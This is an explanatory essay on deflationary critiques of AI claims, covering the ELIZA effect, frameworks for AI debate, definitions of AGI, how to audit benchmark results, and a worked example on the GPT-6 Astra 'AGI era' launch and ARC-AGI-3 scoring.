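# Deflationary critiques of AI claims: how to test what is said about machine ability and social impact

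## What deflationary critiques are and what they respond to

A deflationary critique is an argument that a claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is stronger than its evidence supports. The claim might be that a system has reached human-level intelligence, or that AI will soon transform medicine, work or the economy. The critic compares the wording of the claim with the tests, studies or statistics behind it, and usually ends up with a weaker claim that the same evidence does support. The critic may still think the system is useful, or even impressive.

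Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review on the abilities and failures of current AI, objects that such comparisons rest on standard sets of test questions and not on long assessments in real settings. This objection is a deflationary critique, and it leaves open whether ChatGPT diagnoses well.

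Saying that chatbots are no use in medicine would be dismissal rather than deflationary critique. Dismissal is also a strong claim about AI and needs its own evidence. Here the evidence is against it. Morris (2026), in *VET*, points to research in which doctors working with AI diagnosed more effectively than doctors working alone. A moral objection differs from both critique and dismissal. Someone might hold, for example, that hospitals should not hand diagnosis to software whose errors fall mostly on patients from disadvantaged groups. Better average scores would not answer that objection, because it concerns who is harmed.

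Deflationary critiques address two kinds of claims about AI. The first kind is about the system, such as that it understands language, reasons like someone with a PhD, or is conscious. The second is about society, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robotics will make work and money irrelevant within about a decade. Tests of a system are directly relevant to the first kind but are only a start for the second, because social outcomes also depend on what customers, firms and regulators do. For example, Morris notes that robotaxis have better safety records than human drivers but have spread much more slowly than their developers first predicted because of public distrust, regulation and infrastructure.

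Philosophers use the related word "deflationism" more narrowly. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the view that no attribution of mental states to a language model is accurate or appropriate, and "inflationism" as the view that at least some are. Someone can make a deflationary critique, in the sense used here, without being a deflationist. For example, they can accept that a model knows the capital of France and still object that nothing shows it is conscious. The paper defends a similar position. It allows attributions of knowledge, beliefs and desires, which assume little about the nature of mind, but urges much more caution about attributing conscious experience.

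### Models, agents and tests

A language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. During training, the model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the true next word more probable. For example, after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the model should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, had about 175 billion weights. Further training on conversations, instructions and human ratings of answers turns the predictor into a chatbot.

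Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of faults that people reported in real software projects. A system passes a task only if its repair makes the failing checks succeed without breaking anything that worked before. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that scores on this benchmark rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year.

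An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can carry out many steps by itself, such as reading a file, changing it, running the program, looking at the error and trying again. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies memory, tools and repeated attempts. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together. A headline that credits the score to the model alone therefore leaves out the harness.

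The last basic concept is uneven ability, which many writers call "jagged" intelligence. A system may beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. In a well-known example from 2024, models that could write essays and code had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model takes in text as chunks called tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and has no direct access to the letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning.

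People often judge each other by assuming that someone skilled at one task will be good at similar tasks. This often holds for humans, but it is unreliable for AI, whose abilities are uneven. If a system gets top marks in competition mathematics, we still need to check whether it can be trusted with a household budget. Sceptics also cannot infer from one silly mistake that a system will fail at harder work.

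### The ELIZA effect

Claims about an AI system's mind are persuasive largely because the system can converse, and programs could have this effect long before language models existed. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that exchanged typed messages with its users. The program scanned each sentence for keywords, and each keyword had templates attached to it. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", one template found "you" followed later by "me" and cut the sentence into four parts: the words before "you", "you", the words in between, and "me". The matching reply rule placed the third part between "What makes you think I" and "you", which gave "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked the same way whatever the third part meant. If the program found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something from earlier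 in the conversation.

ELIZA's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can plausibly appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so supplied the knowledge and insight themselves. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) adds that the continuity readers perceive in the famous sample dialogue is an illusion, because every reply except the last responds only to the sentence just before it.

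The 1967 paper also has the story that made ELIZA famous. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the work for a long time and knew that ELIZA was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words are fluent is now called the ELIZA effect. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study the program's history, quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who defined it as a readiness to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols.

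The original evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to leave that role, because the replies quickly got worse if they did. People who play along are not necessarily fooled. The secretary's request is also ambiguous, since someone typing about private matters may simply not want the boss to watch. Berry and Ciston found that the wording of the sample dialogue changed between the archived drafts and the published paper, which suggests that it was tidied up somewhat. However, Smithsonian Magazine quotes Weizenbaum's remark from 1966 that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. It is a separate question whether such people are deluded. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that speakers can use the same sentence about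 a chatbot's mind to express quite different states, and it leaves open when such attributions are rational.

*AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) reviews several recent surveys, which provide better evidence. In one, about 20% of a representative sample of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists. In another, most participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to GPT-3, a voice chatbot and even a robot vacuum cleaner. Most experts doubt that current systems are conscious, though many are less sure about future ones. Asking a chatbot does not help, because developers train chatbots in how to discuss the subject, so its answer is weak evidence whether it claims or denies consciousness.

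So the ELIZA effect is a good reason to discount the impression that a conversation leaves, but it doesn't settle what the system can do. A handful of rules account for everything ELIZA did, while a modern language model can also pass tests that nobody could pass by turning questions around. Weizenbaum also noticed the opposite temptation. Once someone explains a program, the observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. That demotion was fair for ELIZA, but as a general habit it would deny any machine credit as soon as people understood how it worked.

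### Two maps of the debate

Arguments about AI tend to combine a view about ability with a view about society, and often with a moral attitude. Two schemes from 2026 help to separate these elements.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, draw a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take bottlenecks, the steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. The top left is technological determinism, the view that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will remove every bottleneck. Many heads of AI companies talk this way, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. The bottom right holds people who treat existing professions, organisations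 and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. The authors put themselves at the top right because they take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. The bottom left would hold anyone who takes neither seriously.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a determinist who predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. The usual reply is that discovering drugs was never the main obstacle, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept this reply and then ask whether testing could itself become faster, for instance through computer simulation. A deflationary critique that stops at "trials take years" shows that the prediction is too confident, but not that trials will always take so long. The chart is also an advertisement, since Kapoor and colleagues drew it to announce a new research organisation and placed that organisation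 in the corner they call sparsely populated. Its two axes are still useful, because they separate questions that enthusiasts and sceptics often treat as one.

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, uses a framework called VET to sort public talk about AI along three dimensions. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is. Effectiveness is how accurate and reliable the speaker thinks it is, ideally compared with a stated baseline such as a typical human expert. Trajectory is how quickly the speaker expects AI's technology, adoption and impact to change. Combinations of these dimensions produce four common narratives.

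| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Typical claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | AI will match people at nearly everything within a few years and bring abundance |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | AI cannot work as its developers promise |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | AI will take decades to spread, as electricity did |

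Morris argues that all four exaggerate something, including normalcy, whose best-known statement is the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" by Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the three people behind the chart. She cites as counterevidence AI solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, a model that Anthropic held back because it found so many critical security flaws, and the laboratories' use of AI to speed up their own research. Most of this is evidence of fast technical progress, but the case for normalcy rests mainly on slow adoption and impact. Morris gives less evidence on that point, chiefly layoffs at some software companies and weaker hiring of junior programmers.

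The three kinds of trajectory can thus vary independently, although Morris merges effectiveness and trajectory into a single axis in her diagram. Kapoor and colleagues now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects appear. That combination fits none of the four rows, and many of the more careful deflationary critiques now start from it.

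A deflationary critique is an argument about a particular claim, so it does not belong to any one row of the table. It can target either a forecast of extinction or a sceptic's assertion that AI has no value. Against the sceptic, the critic could point, as Morris does, to the software companies that now expect their engineers to use AI coding tools.

### Fast progress, modest effects

AI's abilities have risen very fast, but its measured economic effects remain modest. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a summary of the report carried by AAP, notes that in 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and completed some software tasks that would take a programmer several hours. AI has since solved research problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Yet Thompson (2026), in *The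 Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed in May that US economic growth was average and unemployment still below 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Productivity growth has looked stronger, at roughly 2.5%, but *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustment for the business cycle. The commentator Richard Hanania points out that people who predicted that AI would get much better very quickly have been right, while those who predicted that it would transform the world are still waiting. Large effects may be on their way but held up by bottlenecks, the tests may overstate what the systems can do, or both may be partly true.

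Errors in either direction do harm. People who overestimate AI may rely on it for tasks it does badly, or change their savings, education or career plans to prepare for changes that do not come when expected. Exaggerated fear also does harm. Morris cites the man who attacked Altman's home in early 2026 and tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. People who underestimate AI may never learn to use tools that would help them, and governments that expect decades of gradual change may prepare too late for a sudden jump, for example in AI's ability to find security flaws.

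Excessive doubt is easy to mistake for prudence because the people it harms are less visible. Morris recommends comparing AI with what people have now, not with perfection. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system because of its exam-style scores may harm patients whose cases look nothing like the exam. But it also harms patients if it rejects an imperfect system that makes fewer mistakes than its own doctors.

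## How to turn a grand claim into statements that can be checked

Many claims about AI are too vague to test. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That is more precise than most predictions of its kind, since it names a job and a year. Yet two people could follow events until the end of 2027 and still disagree about whether Aschenbrenner was right. To make such a claim checkable, write down six things:

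1. Which system the claim covers. "Models" could mean a chatbot that anyone can use, or an agent that a laboratory runs privately with a better harness and far more computing power.
2. Which ability. Researchers choose questions, write code, run experiments and decide what the results mean, and a system may be good at only some of this.
3. Compared with whom. A recent graduate and the best scientist at OpenAI are both AI researchers.
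4. Under what conditions. The answer may depend on how much time, money and human help the system gets, and on how many attempts.
5. By what date.
6. What observation would show the claim false.

Aschenbrenner's wording leaves the last item open. If no model can do a researcher's work by the deadline, he can still maintain that it had been plausible. A testable version might be: "By the end of 2027, an AI agent sold to the public will complete at least half of a set of month-long research projects without human help and for less than a junior researcher's pay. Experts who do not know who did the work will rate it as highly as the work of junior researchers." If the agent completed fewer than half, this version would be false. Aschenbrenner might reject it as too strict, so a fair critic prints his original words next to it and also tries an easier version, since otherwise the critic may refute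 something that nobody claimed.

The comparison group causes the most trouble. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort are allowed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" cannot be used in a theoretical definition, because people differ too much and there is no agreed list of tasks. That may be right for a theory, but a practical test only needs to name a group, as in "more accurate than the median of 50 radiologists reading the same 200 scans."

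### From a score to an economy

Grand claims often go from a test score to a forecast about the economy through several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) discusses the high score that OpenAI reported for its model GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a qualifying exam for American lawyers. Someone could reason from that score to an economic forecast as follows.

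| Step | Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | GPT-4 did well on the bar exam | The questions, the harness and the marking |
| Ability | It can reason about law | Results on new and reworded questions |
| General ability | It can reason about anything | Results on many unrelated tasks, some of them chosen by sceptics |
| Job | It can do a lawyer's work | Trials on real cases, with missing facts and costly errors |
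| Economy | It will transform professional work | Data on adoption, prices, output and employment |

A person's exam score is usually good evidence of ability, because someone who answers a question correctly can normally answer a similar one. A business school professor gave ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question, but when Mitchell wrote another question about the same concept, ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. We can infer little about current systems from one question put to a 2023 chatbot, but the result shows why a tester should vary the questions before claiming that a system has an ability.

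Even an excellent AI system may be unable to take over a job. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives the example of a medical researcher. Part of that job is running experiments on people, which society does not let AI systems do on their own authority. A system without that permission cannot replace the researcher.

Doubts about the steps also compound. Suppose a reader thinks each of the four steps after the score is 80% likely, given the one before. The probability that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. But the forecast could still come true if a step fails, because the economy could change by another route. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect AI to have transformative effects long before it resembles people in every respect. Likewise, a sceptic can't conclude that AI will be economically unimportant just because it lacks general ability.

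### Human ages and university degrees

Comparisons with human development skip most of this chain, because a single label such as "high-school level" suggests a score, an ability and general ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He acknowledged that such comparisons are "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven".

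Developers used an estimated 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as GPT-2. Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. From this he inferred another jump as large as the one from preschool to high school, which could produce systems as capable as people with PhDs. Computing power can be measured, but nobody has measured how many school years of ability a 100,000-fold increase adds. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists the high-school comparison as the first "leap of faith" in the argument.

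Altman used a similar series to present GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert". Aschenbrenner had compared GPT-3 to an elementary-school student, and he also placed GPT-4 a stage lower than Altman did. Both men knew the models well, but no measurement could settle which of them was right.

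Altman was describing an impression from conversation, which is weak evidence, as the ELIZA effect shows. OpenAI nevertheless promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in its written announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025). A PhD certifies that a person has carried out original research in one field, often over several years, which is different from answering questions well in many fields. Futurism reported that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, responded in September 2025 that chatbots could still make mistakes in high-school maths and simple counting.

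A school year can sum up a child's abilities because they tend to grow together, but it can't sum up a system whose abilities are uneven. An invented system might perform like someone with 20 years of schooling on factual knowledge, 18 on mathematics and 1 on remembering last week's conversation. Its average is 13 years, about the level of a school leaver. If the tester counts memory twice, the average falls to 10, about the level of a fifteen-year-old, though the system has not changed. A user could not tell from either average that its memory is so poor. OpenAI's chief scientist seems to see this difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* takes its headline from the title of his essay on the company's September 2026 model.

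Scoring each ability separately avoids averaging strengths with weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests from human psychology to measure AI in ten areas. The systems examined did well on tests that required knowledge and very badly at storing new long-term memories.

The school comparison still gets the direction and speed of progress right. GPT-2 could hardly count to five, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students on college entrance exams. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, the best models rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. The researchers who built MATH had thought such gains would probably need new algorithms, and professional forecasters also predicted far too little progress. This rapid improvement is the most useful point in Aschenbrenner's essay, and readers would miss it if they dismissed the essay because GPT-4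 is not really like a teenager. The point can be made without that comparison by reporting scores on the same test, under the same conditions, year by year.

### Moravec's paradox

If AI does not follow the human order of difficulty, perhaps it follows the reverse order. This idea is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. He argued that perception and movement draw on a billion years of evolution, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seems difficult because people are still bad at it.

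In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan reports that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a broad sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, such as playing soccer or searching the web, and rarely those that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

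If each of the four groups contains 100 tasks, people find 200 tasks hard. Machines find 100 of those easy and 100 hard, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if we remove the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that people find hard is easy for machines, and the paradox appears to hold without exception.

Narayanan suggests looking instead at whether a task is closed or open. Chess is closed, because it has complete rules and a clear result. Legal argument is open, and nobody can give a system instant and accurate feedback on a million arguments. He thinks people who miss this difference wrongly infer from success at chess that AI will soon run companies, and wrongly assume that robots will stay clumsy because movement is "hard" for AI. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance improved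 sharply around 2012.

Narayanan's distinction between open and closed fields also needs care. He wrote that expert reasoning in open fields such as scientific research was still "very much unsolved". AI's later successes with long-standing mathematical problems fit his account, because mathematics is closed in the sense that a proof is either valid or not. But they also show that some of the hardest research people do is closed in this sense.

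A more modest version of Moravec's paradox is still defensible. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims only that how hard a task is for humans is at best weakly correlated with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining objects in photographs until the 2010s. If Erdil is right, neither the human order of difficulty nor its reverse is a good guide to what AI can do, and the only way to find out whether AI can do a task is to test it on that task.

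### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the grandest of these claims and the hardest to define. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, the company's co-founder Shane Legg coined the term in 2001, unaware that the researcher Mark Gubrud had already used it. Three current definitions show how widely its meaning now varies.

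François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, describes AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Suppose two systems play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds of practice and the other after ten million. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. If people can learn even one skill much faster than a system can, that would count against the claim that the system is AGI as ARC Prize describes it.

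OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work largely by themselves and outperform people at "most economically valuable work". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes an earlier version of the idea, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's "employment test", in which machines have to do the jobs people are paid for. The charter doesn't define "most", which could refer to the number of occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and it is unclear whether plumbing and nursing count. Which work is economically valuable also changes, because the price of a task falls once machines can do it cheaply, and people switch to other work.

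Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, from "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his two-stage test. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system then spend months looking for a task at which it falls short. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg accepted that an undiscovered weakness might remain, but thought that it would be enough for practical purposes if a serious search found none.

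Legg's is the easiest of the three to falsify, since failing one ordinary task is enough. Its critics think the standard is too low. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses Legg of moving the goalposts by asking only for typical human performance. Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, sets a much higher standard. In remarks from January 2026 that Marcus transcribes, he required all human cognitive abilities, including those of an Einstein or a Mozart.

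Whether a claim is true can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, testing it against several families of definition with evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on learning efficiency or a psychological profile did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on AI replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and the systems have improved greatly since. A new assessment might well reach different results, but it would still have to state which definition it used.

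### Whether AGI is a milestone

Kapoor and Narayanan think a better definition of AGI would not help much. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that AGI's arrival, unlike that of the first atomic bomb, would be neither observable nor actionable. Definitions based on AI's effects, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world, so testing a system against them in a laboratory is a "category error". Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are hard to test, because researchers cannot easily observe understanding. Definitions based on benchmarks are testable, but encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests and do little else.

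Their case that nothing would follow from AGI has two main parts. The economic part is that firms need decades to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work around a new technology, while workers move to tasks that machines do not yet do. The part about danger separates what a system can do (capability) from what people allow it to do (power). A very capable system without access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons has little power, and people can decide whether to grant it more.

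The best reply came partly from Kapoor and Narayanan themselves. In November 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and rapidly transforms the world. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that if such systems were built and deployed within a decade, "things would not be normal at all". This concession is important because their economic argument relies on workers moving to new tasks, and strong AGI would by definition be better at that than the workers.

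*AGI is not a milestone* also argues that strong AGI could not emerge from a laboratory alone, because building it would require long feedback from use in the real world. *AI 2027* disagrees. This dispute is about how developers could build such a system, so analysing the word "AGI" will not resolve it. *AGI is not a milestone* is convincing as a criticism of companies that announce AGI after good test results, but much less convincing as an argument that no level of ability would matter. A change can also be large without a sharp threshold, as when businesses gradually came to depend on the internet.

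According to the newsletter essay *Why there is no AGI*, a clause that let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring AGI was in force until the two companies removed it in April 2026.

### Worked example: "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) adds that Brockman believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He was more tentative when he told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once expected.

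The first step is to establish who made the claim. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim to AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier. A headline saying that OpenAI has declared AGI therefore overstates what happened. The next step is to replace "AGI era" with statements that evidence could contradict.

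| Checkable statement | What would show it false | Evidence in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra can do most ordinary computer work alone | People have to step in on most tasks | It passed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests longer workflows |
| Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Blind comparisons across many occupations favour people | The launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work |
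| Astra learns any skill as efficiently as people do | People learn some skill much faster | ARC Prize saw major progress, but did not call Astra AGI |
| Astra matches people at all typical cognitive tasks | Testers find one at which it falls short | Legg called declarations of AGI premature |
| In a few years, people will see Astra as the first AGI | By then, most experts name another system or none | Too early to tell |

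The computer-use results are good evidence of progress. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. But without a human result for comparison, the pass rate cannot show that Astra outperforms anyone, which OpenAI's own definition of AGI requires. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that another benchmark was missing. That benchmark would have been more relevant, although it could not have shown how Astra performs across most paid work either.

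The evidence is stronger on Chollet's definition. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7% with the standard one, and used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the benchmark uses small game worlds with fixed rules and goals. Legg gave his judgement, relayed in CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, 13 days after the launch. Nobody outside OpenAI could have spent months searching Astra for weaknesses by then, so the claim was untested as well as premature on Legg's definition.

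Brockman's prediction about how people will look back on Astra is the oddest part, because it concerns a label. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had already announced in March that AGI had arrived, so even people who agree that it is here disagree about which system achieved it. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Astra can do more computer work by itself than OpenAI's earlier models and is far better at unfamiliar puzzles.

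OpenAI did act on a different threshold at the same launch. Its safety rules define a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed Astra's release for more safety tests, then judged that it had reached this level and restricted its most dangerous abilities to a small group of trusted users.

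## How to check what was run before accepting a result

A precise claim still needs a result to support it, and every result comes from running a system under particular conditions. Eight questions cover most of what can go wrong.

| Check | Question | How a problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Did the developer or an outsider run the test, and what do they gain from the result? | Only the developer has the questions, the logs or the marking |
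| Model version | Can anyone else use this model at this setting? | The score belongs to an internal version or to a setting that nobody can buy |
| Harness | Did every system get the same memory, tools and instructions? | Two scores in one chart come from different harnesses |
| Attempts | How many runs were there, and which one did the developer report? | A best score appears without an average or a range |
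| Human help | Did people supply the strategy, fix mistakes or pick the best answer? | The system does well on tasks its designers had seen and fails on others |
| Cost | Does the price include failed runs and people's time? | The price covers only the run that worked, or there is no price |
| Secrecy | Could the questions, or close variants, be in the training data? | The score jumps on a famous test and much less on a private one like it |
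| Unreported failures | Which tests, tasks or runs are missing? | A benchmark vanishes between launches, or figures change after publication |

Few of these problems involve fraud. A laboratory tests many versions of a model at many settings and has to choose which results to publish. Outsiders could see some of these choices when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's published hallucination rate, which is how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on a mathematics benchmark dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. The score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, on a hacking test doubled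 to 11.5%, but at a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. There may be a milder explanation, since Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, and two of OpenAI's edits raised scores for Anthropic's models. OpenAI put the noise in most evaluations at a few percentage points, which could account for the change in the hallucination rate but is unlikely to explain why a rival's score fell by almost ten points. Chen suggests that companies should have to state what changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would help readers tell the two explanations apart.

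It helps to look for an outside test of the same ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model Astra replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test was 51%. OpenAI's figure of 4.2% comes from a different test, so the two don't contradict each other. But Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's technical documentation left out even the number of questions in its test, so a reader can't tell what the 4.2% is a percentage of.

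Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. ARC Prize is a non-profit, but it takes money from the companies whose models it tests. When it announced its first donations from AI laboratories, it earmarked them for ARC-AGI-3, its newest benchmark. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize discloses its donors, bars staff with a stake in a laboratory from decisions about that laboratory's results, and has a panel of academics review its methods. The panel includes Melanie Mitchell, whose doubts about GPT-4's bar exam score came up earlier. ARC Prize also publishes move-by-move replays of the models' games, which are more useful to a sceptical reader than a promise of independence because anyone can check them for mistakes.

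### How ARC-AGI-3 works

One model can score 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. The benchmark consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a square. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on things almost everyone understands, such as that objects persist and can collide.

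In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint. The player has to discover that lining up the bucket and dipping it will copy a picture shown in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Anthropic's Opus 4.7 played it in the spring. The model had found out what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never worked out how to use them together.

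ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true only in the sense that at least two people finished each game. About ten members of the public tried each one, and ARC Prize dropped any game that fewer than two of them finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers solved one game but only six out of twelve solved another. A typical person would therefore fail several of the games.

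The scoring rule needs the most care. At launch, the score for each level was the lesser of 1 and (human actions ÷ AI actions)². If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system that solved every level of every game in twice as many actions as the human baseline would therefore score 25% overall, and a reader who mistook this for a pass rate would think it had failed three-quarters of the test.

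A system can even score higher while solving fewer levels, because later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, while the slow system that finished the game scores 25%.

Slowness cannot explain the lowest scores, however. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. A model that finished every level just within this limit would still score about (1/5)², or 4%, so a model that scores below 1% solved very little.

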